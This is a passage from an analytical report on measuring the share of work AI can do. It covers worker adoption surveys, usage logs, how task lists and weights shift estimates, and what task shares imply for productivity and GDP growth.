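A representative survey avoids much of this because it includes people who don't use AI. Bick and colleagues surveyed 13,920 US workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important detailed activities in their occupation, and asked which ones they do and which ones AI regularly helps them with. The answers give an adoption rate, the share of people doing an activity who regularly use AI for it.

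By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI in their jobs. Adoption was above 20% in more than four fifths of occupations, but less than 3% of activities had adoption above 50% among the people who do them. Reading documents to gather technical information had the highest rate, at 61%. Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow".

If we take the middle of each bar in their chart of adoption rates, workers used AI for an average of roughly 20% of their activities. This is probably the closest thing to a representative figure for the share of work in which people use AI, but it includes physical work, ignores how long each activity takes, and counts slight help the same as full automation. Google's 21% instead measures the share of an occupation's listed tasks for which enough people used AI to meet a threshold.

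The survey and the logs differ on clerical work. Customer service representatives have the second-highest observed exposure in Anthropic's data, and data entry keyers have an exposure of 67%. In the survey, only 30% of customer service representatives and 27% of data entry keyers said they used AI. Both sources could be right. Massenkoff and McCrory find that customer service tasks increasingly appear in API traffic, where a firm's software may answer customers without involving its staff. The remaining representatives could then truthfully say they don't use AI, so a survey of workers can't detect this kind of automation. It also leaves out people who no longer have the job.

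Surveys have their own weaknesses. People may not notice AI that is built into other software, so Bick and colleagues consider their adoption figures a lower bound. Estimates for single occupations can also be noisy. Their survey found that 61% of construction equipment operators use AI, 41 points more than the rubric would predict. But the analysis includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, where the margin of error is about 22 points, so some of the largest gaps between predicted and actual adoption will be partly due to chance.

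Some people use AI for most of what they do, while others with the same duties hardly use it. This difference is the most useful finding for interpreting logs. The activity explains only about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding the worker's identity raises this to 44%, while adding age, sex, race and education instead raises it to just 13%.

Experience may be part of the reason. Current users who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more activities than newer users did, though this could also be because they were keener on AI from the start. But Bick and colleagues also found that workers were more likely to use AI for a given activity if their other activities were ones for which AI is popular, which fits the idea that learning in one area carries over to others.

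### Handing tasks over

Workers can use AI to help with a task without handing the whole task over to it. In July 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed Americans about ten common kinds of knowledge work. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20% of workers said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor.

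The 20% is a share of workers, not of work, so someone who used to send one weekly spreadsheet to a contractor and now gives it to AI counts in full. The shares for individual tasks are much lower. The highest was for analysing data, which 7.1% of workers said had moved from a person to AI.

An earlier Epoch AI survey, from March 2026, found that AI had replaced existing tasks for 27% of people who use it at work, and created new ones for 21%. The 27% is not comparable with the later 20%, because it excludes workers who don't use AI.

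In the July survey, the share of people using AI for a task ranged from 25% for maintaining records to 57% for designing computer systems or software. Most said AI did only part of the work. Even in software design, only 10% said AI did all or most of the work, and the figure was below 7% for every other task.

Workers reported saving time on 37% of tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% of those where it did most or all. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. People may have spent the extra time correcting AI's mistakes or doing a more thorough job, but the survey can't distinguish the two. Workers used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none, including only 6% with no changes.

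### Use is neither a floor nor a ceiling for capability

Records of AI use can overstate what AI can do because they include failed attempts, so the share of work people use AI for is not a lower bound on the share it can perform. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a human longer, so the records include long tasks that it often fails. Even successful use may cover only a small part of a task. A lawyer who asks AI to improve one sentence of a contract is using it for contract drafting, but this isn't evidence that AI could draft a whole contract.

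Records of use can understate what AI can do, because many people don't use AI for work that it helps their colleagues with. In the Epoch AI survey, 43% of those who design software didn't use AI for it. Some of them may have unusually difficult projects, but probably not all of them do. Others may have an employer who forbids AI, or may never have learned to use it well. Low use among receptionists, at under 8%, is harder to interpret, because the rubric's high rating for their work is only a judgement.

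When Anthropic asked its linked sample of users what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own, their answers were systematically higher than the observed exposure of their occupations in the logs. These regular Claude users may be too optimistic. They may also know of abilities that they rarely use, or that they use through a competitor's product.

Anthropic has tried to correct for failed attempts by weighting task coverage by Claude's success rate, but this helps only for tasks that people already bring to Claude. Suppose people use AI for 30% of cognitive work, and it can do two thirds of that work well. Then AI can do at least 20% of cognitive work. It might be able to do none or all of the other 70%, so the true share could be anywhere from 20% to 90%. More conversations of the same kind would not narrow that range, which would require testing AI on work that people haven't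 been giving it.

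## How does the choice of task units and weights change the estimate?

Testing AI on more of people's work would narrow that range, but the share would still depend on how researchers divide the work into tasks and how much weight they give each task. Two researchers who agree on exactly which hours of a job AI can do could therefore publish different percentages.

O\*NET's task statements differ widely in how much work they cover. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* that dental hygienists clean deposits from teeth about six times a day and run a community health clinic about once every 1,000 working days, yet each task is one statement. For airline pilots, one statement covers monitoring their instruments, which they do for most of a flight.

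A single statement also covers easy and hard instances of the same work. "Write fiction or nonfiction prose" includes both a birthday verse and a history of the Ottoman Empire. Suppose a programmer fixes nine bugs that take ten minutes each and one that takes 16 hours, and AI can fix only the nine. AI can then do 90% of the fixes, but these take only 9% of the bug-fixing time.

### One job on four task lists

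A hypothetical office manager spends a 40-hour week writing reports (16 hours), ordering, receiving and storing supplies (8 hours) and meeting suppliers (16 hours). AI can write the reports. It can also place the orders, which take 2 of the 8 hours spent on supplies. A rater counts a task only if AI can do most of it.

| Task list | Tasks | Tasks AI can do | Share with equal weights | Share with time weights |
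|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1 | 33% | 40% |
| Supplies split into three | 5 | 2 | 40% | 45% |
| Supplies split into three, reports into four | 8 | 5 | 63% | 45% |
| Supplies split into three, meetings into four | 8 | 2 | 25% | 45% |

With equal weights, the share ranges from 25% to 63% for the same AI and week. Weighting by time removes the effect of splitting the reports or the meetings, because the parts still add up to 16 hours.

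Time weights can't remove the effect of splitting the supplies task, because AI can do only part of that task. When it was listed as a single task, the rater counted none of its eight hours, even though AI could do the two hours of ordering. If ordering had taken six of the eight hours, the rater would have counted all eight, and splitting the task would have lowered the share instead of raising it.

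The bottleneck rule that Mouchel and colleagues use has the same drawback, because it gives the whole task one label. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) describes a method that avoids this, in which an LLM divides each O\*NET task into subtasks, estimates what percentage of the time each takes, and rates each one separately. The supplies task would then count as 25% instead of 0%, though the time percentages are the LLM's guesses.

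### What smaller units reveal

*Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026) split O\*NET's statements into verb-object pairs, so "Acquire, distribute, and store supplies" became three activities. Only 15,989 of the resulting 40,825 pairs were distinct, because many jobs have the same components.

Researchers arranged the activities in a family tree and matched 13,275 AI applications and 20.8 million robots to it. Just 1.6% of the activities accounted for over 60% of AI's estimated market value. Closely related activities also differed widely in whether AI was applied to them. Of the 222 activities in one branch that involve creating information, such as a budget, 99 had at least one AI application and 123 had none. A compound O\*NET statement can easily include activities from both groups.

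Products are an imperfect guide to ability, since AI may be able to do something that nobody has built an application for. The 1.6% also depends on how finely the list divides work. If Cai and colleagues had divided "create video" into ten activities, the percentage would probably be higher, even with no change in AI. They acknowledge that people can break work down in many ways and that theirs isn't the only correct one.

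Smaller units can also be vaguer. For example, the O\*NET tasks behind the activity "select method" include choosing a banding method to identify pairs of chromosomes. Without that context, a rater can't tell whether selecting the method requires a geneticist. Cai and colleagues assume that if AI can do a general activity, it can probably do the more specialised versions too, but they allow for exceptions, which someone has to identify.

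Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, had LLMs break 1,961 O\*NET work activities into 15,817 steps, about eight for each. More than a third of the steps were generic ones, such as reviewing, documenting and following up, which occur in every occupation. The finer division also showed differences within broader groups. For example, the group they called diagnostic analysis included monitoring physical equipment, with an average exposure of 0.03, and analysing data, with 0.60.

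The steps have no durations, so a third of the steps may not take a third of the time. An LLM also wrote the steps to describe how people work, and no one checked them by observing people doing the work.

For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded the screens, clicks and typing of freelancers doing 16 computer-based assignments, with three freelancers on each, and compared the recordings with those of four AI agents. Software grouped the actions into steps. The humans and agents shared 83% of their steps, nearly always in the same order.

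At the next, more detailed level, the similarity mostly disappeared. The agents' steps matched 35% of the steps taken by people who wrote programs, and only 7% of the steps taken by people who didn't. Someone designing a web page usually looks at it and adjusts it by hand, while the agents wrote code even for visual work. The agents were from 2025, and newer ones may work differently. Even so, a study could report close agreement or almost none, depending on the size of the steps it compares.

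### Five ways to weight the same tasks

Suppose the office manager writes 24 reports a year, deals with supplies every hour (2,080 times a year) and meets suppliers daily (260 times). Workers rate the importance of these three tasks at 4, 2 and 5. On the original list, AI can do only the reports, and their share of the job depends on the weights:

| Weights | Share AI can do |
|---|---|
| Equal | 33% |
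| Importance | 36% |
| Time | 40% |
| Frequency | 1% |

Wages are a fifth option for the weights. They don't change the estimate within this job if every hour earns the same, but they do when someone combines different jobs.

A task's importance is a poor substitute for the time workers spend on it. Barbers rate both cutting hair and sterilising their instruments as highly important, but they surely spend much longer cutting hair. The distinction between core and supplemental tasks, which Eloundou and colleagues used for their weights, is an even worse substitute. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that this distinction explains only 1.3% of the variation in their estimates of the time spent on each task.

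### Time shares from frequency answers

Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, turn O\*NET's frequency ratings into shares of working time in three steps:

1. They multiply the percentage of workers who do the task by the percentage of those workers who chose each of the seven frequency levels.
2. They convert the levels into times per year, from 1 for "yearly or less" to 260 for daily and 2,080 for hourly or more, and calculate the average.
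3. They divide each task's average by the total for all tasks in the occupation.

For example, if 80% of workers do a task, half of them daily (260 times a year) and half more than once a week (104 times a year), the average is 0.8 × (0.5 × 260 + 0.5 × 104), or about 146 times a year.

The method assumes that every task in an occupation takes the same amount of time, so the office manager's reports count for 1% of the job by frequency but 40% by time. Bouquet and Sheffi tested this assumption by recalculating the shares as if non-routine tasks took longer than routine ones. The original shares explained 86% of the variation in the adjusted shares when they assumed non-routine tasks took twice as long, and 56% when they assumed five times as long.

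They think task durations are unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten. That limit seems much too low, since a two-week audit takes almost 1,000 times as long as a five-minute phone call. The test also gives all non-routine tasks the same extra time, so it can't show what happens when some take far longer than others. Mouchel and colleagues use these shares as weights, so their occupation scores depend on the same assumption.

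### Adding how long each instance takes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to estimate the missing durations. For each task, they calculate:

time per day = times per day × hours each time

The first factor comes from O\*NET's frequency answers. For the second, GPT-5.2 compared every pair of tasks in an occupation and picked the one that takes longer each time it is done. These answers produced a ranking of the tasks. A linear program, a standard method for finding the best numbers within a set of constraints, then assigned durations that follow this ranking and add up to a seven-hour day.

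The researchers preferred a ranking of tasks to asking the model for durations directly, because the direct answers added up to more hours than people work. But a ranking doesn't show how much longer one task takes than another, so they had to set a minimum gap between neighbouring tasks. In 64% of occupations, they also had to drop part of the ranking to make the numbers fit.

They checked their rankings against those of 52 workers in five occupations. The correlations were 0.50 to 0.66, about as close as individual workers came to their own group's ranking. That supports the order of the durations, but the workers didn't report how many hours they spend on each task.

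These estimates often conflict with shares based on frequency. Ranking tasks by frequency correlated significantly with ranking them by estimated time in only 131 of 876 occupations, and on average that correlation was negative. Estimates that include duration are closer to what a time share should be, but only records of people's working hours could show which set is more accurate.

Using the new time weights, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recalculated how exposed each occupation is to LLMs:

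| Occupation | Core and supplemental weights | Time weights |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 78% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 76% | 80% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |
| Training and development managers | 35% | 89% |

Massage therapists have several tasks that are exposed to AI, such as keeping treatment records, but they spend most of their time giving massages. Actuaries spend most of their time on a few exposed tasks, such as analysing statistics and calculating premiums. The result for training managers is harder to believe, since much of their work is presumably with people.

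Exposure fell in most occupations but rose in the most exposed ones. Eleven of the 25 most exposed occupations, nine of them clerical or customer service jobs, dropped off the list and were replaced mainly by analytical jobs. This doesn't mean that clerical work is safe. Four of the 11, including bookkeeping clerks, had higher exposure than before but dropped off because the score needed to make the list rose from 73% to 87%.

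### Weighting by wages

Adding up occupations requires a second set of weights. Bouquet and Sheffi combined their time shares with GPT-4's 2023 exposure labels, then weighted the results by employment (in full-time equivalents) and by total wages:

| Type of work | Share of employment | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to an LLM alone | 15.0% | 15.1% |
| Exposed only with added software | 42.0% | 51.2% |
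| Not exposed | 42.9% | 33.6% |

If tool-dependent work gets no credit, weighting by employment and weighting by wages give nearly the same estimate. With half credit, exposure is 36% of employment and 41% of wages, and with full credit it is 57% and 66%. The wage-weighted figures are higher because better-paid work more often needs the added software.

The wage figures weight each hour of a job equally, so an hour a lawyer spends filing counts as much as an hour in court, even though a firm could pay someone else much less to do the filing.

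A few large tasks strongly influence either total. The largest 85 of the 8,491 tasks account for 18% of employment, so mislabeling a handful of them could noticeably change an economy-wide estimate.

### Tasks that depend on each other

A weighted average treats tasks as separate, but people often need the result of one task to do the next. Suppose a job consists of five one-hour steps and AI gets each right 90% of the time. The average is 90%, but if every step has to be right and the failures are independent, AI completes the whole job only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

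If the failures aren't independent, the answer could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It would be 90% if the same difficult cases caused all the failures, and 50% if no case ever failed at more than one step.

The 59% also assumes that nobody corrects anything along the way. Suppose someone checks each step, and AI gets one more try if the checker finds a mistake:

| Checking and retrying | All five steps right |
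|---|---|
| No checks | 59% |
| Checks find every mistake, and a retry works 90% of the time | 95% |
| Checks find 80% of mistakes, and a retry works 90% of the time | 87% |
| Checks find every mistake, but AI always repeats it | 59% |

In the last case, checking is still useful because it shows which work a person has to do. Retrying also doesn't help when a mistake can't be undone, such as sending confidential files to the wrong client.

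For some work, the success rate also falls less with task length than the calculation assumes. In the text assignments that Mertens and colleagues tested, AI output was usable 63% of the time for one-hour assignments and 57% for eight-hour ones. If an eight-hour assignment were eight independent one-hour steps that all had to succeed, its rate would have been about 2%.

### Handing neighbouring tasks to AI together

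In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show why checking AI's work only at the end can be cheaper than checking it after every step, even though errors compound and more attempts fail.

In their model, a firm wants to minimise the time workers spend. A worker can do a step by hand, or give it to AI and check the result. The worker can also give AI several consecutive steps, called a chain, and check only the last one. If the check finds a mistake, AI repeats the whole chain until it succeeds. The expected human time is:

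time for one check of the last step / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Here each *q* is AI's chance of getting a step right. With five steps at 90%, checking after every step takes about 5.6 checks on average, including retries. Checking only at the end takes about 1.7, the average number of attempts AI needs to get all five steps right in one attempt. AI does more work this way, but the model counts AI's work as free.

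Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check AI | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

Considered separately, the first two steps take less time by hand. Giving AI only the third step takes 25 + 6 + 4/0.9 = 35.4 units of time, while giving it all three takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6. The firm therefore gives AI all three steps, including one that AI gets wrong 70% of the time, because doing that step by hand would interrupt the chain of AI steps.

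This result holds only if checking the last step catches mistakes made in the first. If the check had to be more thorough, the chain would still take fewer units overall as long as each check took less than about 9 units instead of 4. The result also depends on each retry having a fresh chance of success. In METR's repeated runs, GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, so retrying would not have completed them.

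The order of tasks also changes the estimate. In another of their examples, two steps suit AI fairly well and two don't. If the two kinds alternate, doing everything by hand is cheapest, at a cost of 28. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, AI does both and the cost falls to about 24. AI's ability to do each step is the same in both cases, but the share of steps it does rises from 0% to 50%.

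Chains can also remove handovers between people, in which one worker has to explain what is finished and the next has to understand it. If AI takes over steps that two people used to do, one person can check the result and no handover is needed. But AI can also make handovers quicker, for example by writing the notes, which makes it easier to divide work among more people. The model therefore doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

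To test the model, Demirer and colleagues asked an LLM to put each occupation's O\*NET tasks in order, then marked the tasks for which people used Claude. The marked tasks formed runs that averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than chance would produce. A task was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be marked if the task next to it was marked, after allowing for differences between occupations or types of work.

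This is only weak evidence of chaining. The Claude data show that people used AI for both tasks, but not that anyone handed them over together. Neighbouring tasks are also often similar, and the statistical controls may not fully account for that.

Demirer and colleagues also studied business processes whose order practitioners had written down. Among processes with the same share of exposed steps, AI use was lower where those steps were more scattered. They found no clear effect of scattering in the O\*NET data. They suggest that the LLM's ordering of those tasks may be too imprecise to reveal one. This is plausible, but it also lets them keep their model despite the unclear result.

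### Work that is missing from the list

Better units and weights can't account for work that no task statement mentions, such as finding out which manager will object to a budget. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that O\*NET's lists are incomplete and that new tasks take time to appear in them.

Wang and colleagues' recordings contain some of this missing work. One agent couldn't analyse a dataset because it couldn't find the right files. When a person found them first, the agent finished the analysis correctly, and the work took 69% less time than it took a person alone. People also did useful things that the instructions didn't ask for. Two of the three freelancers who designed a web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, but none of the agents did.

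Using AI also creates work. Freelancers who gave AI a whole assignment spent time explaining what they wanted, reviewing the results and fixing mistakes, and took 17.7% longer than people working without AI. Those who used it for single steps were 24.3% faster. However, the slowdown is based on only about three recordings, since about a quarter of the 48 recordings involved AI and only a quarter of those involved handing over the whole assignment. The people who handed everything over may also have been less skilled to begin with.

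It is unclear how much work the task lists omit. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that the listed tasks take up seven hours of an eight-hour day, leaving one hour for breaks and everything else. If a fifth of someone's work were missing from the list and AI could do half of the listed work, it could do from 40% to 60% of the whole job.

Adding the missing tasks would help, but updating the list can also remove work that AI has taken over. Suppose AI takes over a 10-hour task in a 40-hour week and a person spends 3 hours checking it. On the old list, AI does 25% of the work, though the worker saves only 7 hours. An updated list might drop the old task and add the checking. If AI can do none of the tasks on that list, its share falls to 0%, even though it is doing as much as before. To track AI's progress, researchers would need to keep measuring against the work people did in a fixed year.

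## What does a given task share imply for output and growth?

Suppose researchers agree on a task list and weights, and find that AI can do 90% of the work in an occupation. The potential increase in output per worker then depends mostly on the remaining 10%.

### The arithmetic of the remaining work

If a worker needs one hour per unit of output and AI does a share *s* of the work without using any of the worker's time, each unit takes the worker only 1 − *s* hours. The worker can then produce up to 1/(1 − *s*) times as much. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the parts of a program that don't benefit from extra processors limit how much those processors can speed up the whole program.

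| Share AI does | Maximum output per worker | If the share is one point higher |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.04 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 11.1 times |
| 98% | 50 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | No limit |

Small errors therefore matter far more when the share is high. If the true share is 35% instead of 30%, the maximum rises from 1.43 to 1.54, but if it is 95% instead of 90%, the maximum doubles from 10 to 20. None of the methods described so far is accurate to within five points, so an estimate of around 90% is of little use for working out how much output could grow.

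The assumption that AI takes none of the worker's time also matters more at high shares. Suppose checking AI's work takes 5% as long as doing that work by hand. The maximum at a 50% share barely changes, from 2 to 1.9. At 99% it drops from 100 to about 17, because the worker now spends most of the day checking.

Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* applies the same formula to the whole economy, following a model by the economist Ben Jones. Automating an industry that makes up a share *x* of GDP can multiply GDP by at most 1/(1 − x). For software, at 2% of GDP, the maximum gain is about 2%. The essay puts all cognitive labour at 30% of GDP or more. At 30%, the maximum gain is about 43%, or roughly 3.5% a year if the change takes a decade. This calculation holds the rest of the economy fixed. GDP would rise further if AI made discoveries that other industries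 could use or if former office workers took up other jobs.

### Acemoglu's four factors

Daron Acemoglu reached a much smaller number. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated the effect on total factor productivity (TFP), which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. The calculation rests on Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small improvement in one activity raises TFP in proportion to that activity's share of the economy. *AI Economics* (2026) writes it as a product of four factors:

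TFP gain ≈ exposed share × profitable share × labour share × gain per task

Acemoglu took the exposed share of work, about 20%, from the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Of that exposed work, 23% would be worth automating. Automating a task is estimated to save 27% of its labour costs, the average of a 40% saving in a writing experiment and a 14% gain in a customer support study. Labour makes up about 57% of costs in the exposed industries. Multiplying these figures (0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57) gives a total gain of about 0.7% over ten years.

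The next table changes one factor at a time. The exposed share of 41% is Bouquet and Sheffi's wage-weighted figure, which gives half credit to tool-dependent work. The 80% saving is Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations. No newer figure exists for the profitable share, so the table uses its upper limit.

| Factor changed | From | To | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
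| Exposed share | 20% | 41% | 1.5% |
| Gain per task | 27% | 80% | 2.1% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 100% | 3.1% |
| All three | | | 19% |

The profitable share holds the result down the most, though changing no single factor would make the result large. It is also the factor least connected to LLMs, because the 23% comes from a 2024 study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, where a firm often had to pay for a system built for one purpose. An LLM can do many different tasks without being rebuilt for each, and according to Windows on Theory, the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold or more per year. Software, checking and legal obstacles still cost money, so the right figure is below 100%, but 23% looks too low for text-based work.

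Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) reuses Acemoglu's framework with newer studies. It counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, so its exposed share has the same cutoff problem as the counts of exposed workers.

Other critics object to what the formula leaves out. According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, the paper's biggest problem is that it claims to cover all of AI's economic effects but omits the most important channels. For example, the formula has no term for new products or faster research. This objection seems right about the paper's scope, but it doesn't show that the missing effects are large within ten years. When Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) added research to their model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the addition raised labour productivity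 by well under 1% by 2030, even in their most extreme scenario, because physical tasks still limited the pace of research. They consider this a lower bound, since their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

### Time saved in Claude conversations

Anthropic used the same theorem and got a result about fifteen times larger. For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long a professional would have needed for each piece of work without AI, and how long the user had spent with it. The average was 1.4 hours without AI, and the estimated saving was about 80%. Claude also estimated how workers in each occupation divide their time among O\*NET tasks. The researchers then calculated:

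labour productivity gain = Σ (task's share of all wages × ln(time without AI / time with AI))

Tasks that didn't appear in the conversations counted as zero. The total implied that if all workers adopted the AI of late 2025 over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year and total factor productivity by an extra 1.1 points.

An 80% saving makes the work five times as fast, and ln 5 is 1.61. If every task had that saving, a ten-year gain of 18% would require tasks worth about 11% of wages (0.18 / 1.61). Acemoglu's exposed and profitable shares multiply to 4.6%. Anthropic therefore counted roughly 2.4 times as much work, with three times the saving per task, and using the logarithm doubled the calculated gain from that saving (1.61 instead of 0.80). These three differences account for nearly all of the gap, and most of it comes from the last two, which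 raise the gain per task.

That gain is also the least certain input. Conversations with Claude don't show what users do afterwards, such as checking facts or rewriting a draft. If the average task took 17 minutes with AI and another 17 minutes of checking, the saving would be 60% instead of 80%, and the extra growth would fall from 1.8 percentage points to about 1.0. Randomised trials have mostly found smaller savings, between 14% and 56%, and in one trial AI made people slower. People also use Claude for work they expect it to help with, so the savings may not apply to every instance of a task.

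Anthropic checked Claude's time estimates against 1,000 software tasks with recorded durations. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. This is a respectable result, but the check covered only one field and tested estimates of how long tasks take without AI, not how much time AI saves.

In January 2026, Anthropic multiplied each task's gain by Claude's success rate, which lowered the result to 1.2 points a year for ordinary conversations and 1.0 for API use. A less prominent choice, which tasks to count, had a bigger effect. The sample had grown from 100,000 conversations to a million, so many rare tasks appeared in the data for the first time. Anthropic counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations. Counting every task with at least 15 would have given about 5 points a year. Anthropic chose the threshold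 of 200 because it reproduced the earlier 1.8, so the agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation.

Official statistics can't yet show which estimate is closer. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth has been small so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, whereas Anthropic's figure assumes everyone uses it.

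### When the slow tasks limit output

Hulten's theorem is accurate for small improvements. For large ones, the effect on output also depends on whether the improved tasks can replace the others. For example, teachers who plan lessons in half the time still have to teach them. Growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", a phrase Anthropic quotes from the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones.

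Suppose AI speeds up half of a job and the other half stays as it is. If AI doubles the speed of its half, output rises to 1.33 times its original level. A tenfold speed-up raises it to 1.82 times, a hundredfold speed-up raises it to 1.98 times, and no speed-up can more than double it. After a tenfold speed-up, better AI for the same tasks adds less than 10% to output.

Economists call the slow tasks weak links, and often use computers to illustrate how weak links limit growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) repeats Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Over that period, the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

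In the growth model that Jones and Tonetti present in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), automating a task helps mainly because machines improve faster than people do, so the task keeps getting cheaper. They estimate that productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster on tasks done by capital than on tasks done by labour. A February abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put a similar figure at 5 points, and Jones and Tonetti warn in the March version that the numbers may change. Automation accounts for around half of past growth in the model, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

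Simulations of future growth vary widely. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites a result in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Jones concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links.

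Korinek and colleagues, including Jones, use a related model to turn task shares into GDP. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, reports the task shares behind their three scenarios for 2030:

| Scenario | AI's share of tasks | GDP compared with no AI | 1/(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | +4% |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | +14% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | +32% | Nearly +50% |

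The extreme scenario corresponds to almost half of today's *cognitive* work. In all three scenarios, GDP rises by less than the simple formula would allow, partly because AI's work in the model needs capital, which takes time to build. Each point of task share adds more to GDP in the higher scenarios, partly because it is a larger fraction of the work that remains. The scenarios also differ in how much AI improves each task and how many firms adopt it.

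### Moving work towards what AI does well

The mix of tasks needed to produce a unit of output can often change, but Amdahl's law assumes that it is fixed. For example, a company that can get market research almost free may order much more of it and manage with fewer meetings.

Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At 0, the proportions are fixed. The higher σ is, the more easily people can replace slow tasks with cheap ones. In the standard production function that Korinek and colleagues use, if AI does a share *s* for free and all the freed workers can move to the remaining tasks, the maximum becomes:

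(1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (1 − σ))

With a share of 50%, output can at most double when σ is 0 and quadruple when σ is 0.5. When σ is 1 or more, there is no limit. σ can therefore matter more than the task share, and nobody knows its value well. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but note that published estimates lie on both sides of 1. Jones and Tonetti assume a lower value. In January, Anthropic calculated extra growth of 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points a year with σ at 0.5, and 2.2 to 2.6 with σ at 1.5.

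Reorganisation can also shorten the remaining tasks. Suppose a monthly report takes nine hours to compile and one hour to discuss, and AI does the compiling. The human time per report falls to a tenth of the original. If managers can then ask the AI for figures whenever they need them, the discussion might take only 15 minutes, and the time falls to a fortieth of the original. The discussion could also grow to two hours if the AI produces more figures than managers need. Anthropic points out that the largest gains from electricity and computing came from reorganising production, which its own method can't predict.

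Optimists also expect the weak links to disappear sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because automation will come earlier than Jones's scenarios allow. Windows on Theory gives an example in which the share of work that AI can't do halves every six months. AI would then go from half of an industry's tasks to 31 out of 32 in two years, and the maximum increase in output per worker would go from 2-fold to 32-fold. Windows on Theory calls this assumption extremely aggressive because it ignores how slowly firms adopt technology. If AI instead took over 9% of the remaining tasks each year, the same change would take about 29 years.

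The flat curve that Mertens and colleagues found for text-based office tasks gives some reason to expect the slower pace. However, past automation is a poor guide if AI can do all the remaining tasks. According to *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise the growth rate. No weak links would then remain to slow the economy, so the two camps disagree mainly about how long full automation will take.

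### How much human work does a job need?

All of these calculations require an estimate of how much work must still be done by humans. Researchers usually base it on data about how people spend their time now, which is a different quantity.

In a 2016 study by Christine Sinsky and colleagues, observers followed 57 American physicians for 430 hours. The physicians spent 27% of their time face to face with patients and 49% on health records and desk work. If AI did everything except the face-to-face part, each physician could see at most 3.7 times as many patients (1 / 0.27).

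But the observers recorded how long physicians spent with patients, not how long patients needed. If patients would do as well with half that time, the limit would be 7.4 times current output. If visits are too short and good care needs 40% of the current working time per patient, the limit would be 2.5 times. Some of the desk work may also be unnecessary. If a hospital could drop it without using AI, that gain would not depend on what AI can do.

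Legal requirements don't fix the minimum either. The law may require a radiologist to sign each report, but signing takes seconds. Reading the scan carefully enough to be willing to sign takes longer, and how much of that reading is necessary depends on how far the radiologist can trust the AI.

None of the exposure ratings, benchmarks or usage records measures this minimum. O\*NET's frequency answers describe current habits, as do the time shares that Bouquet and Sheffi or Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues derive from them. A better study would record the human hours that many clinics use per successfully treated patient and look at the clinics that use the fewest. Economists have used similar methods since the 1970s to compare the efficiency of hospitals and bank branches. The result would only be the lowest figure achieved so far, but repeating the study as AI improves would show whether it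 is falling.

### Jobs when a tenth is left

In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that whether this happens depends on demand and on what kind of work remains.

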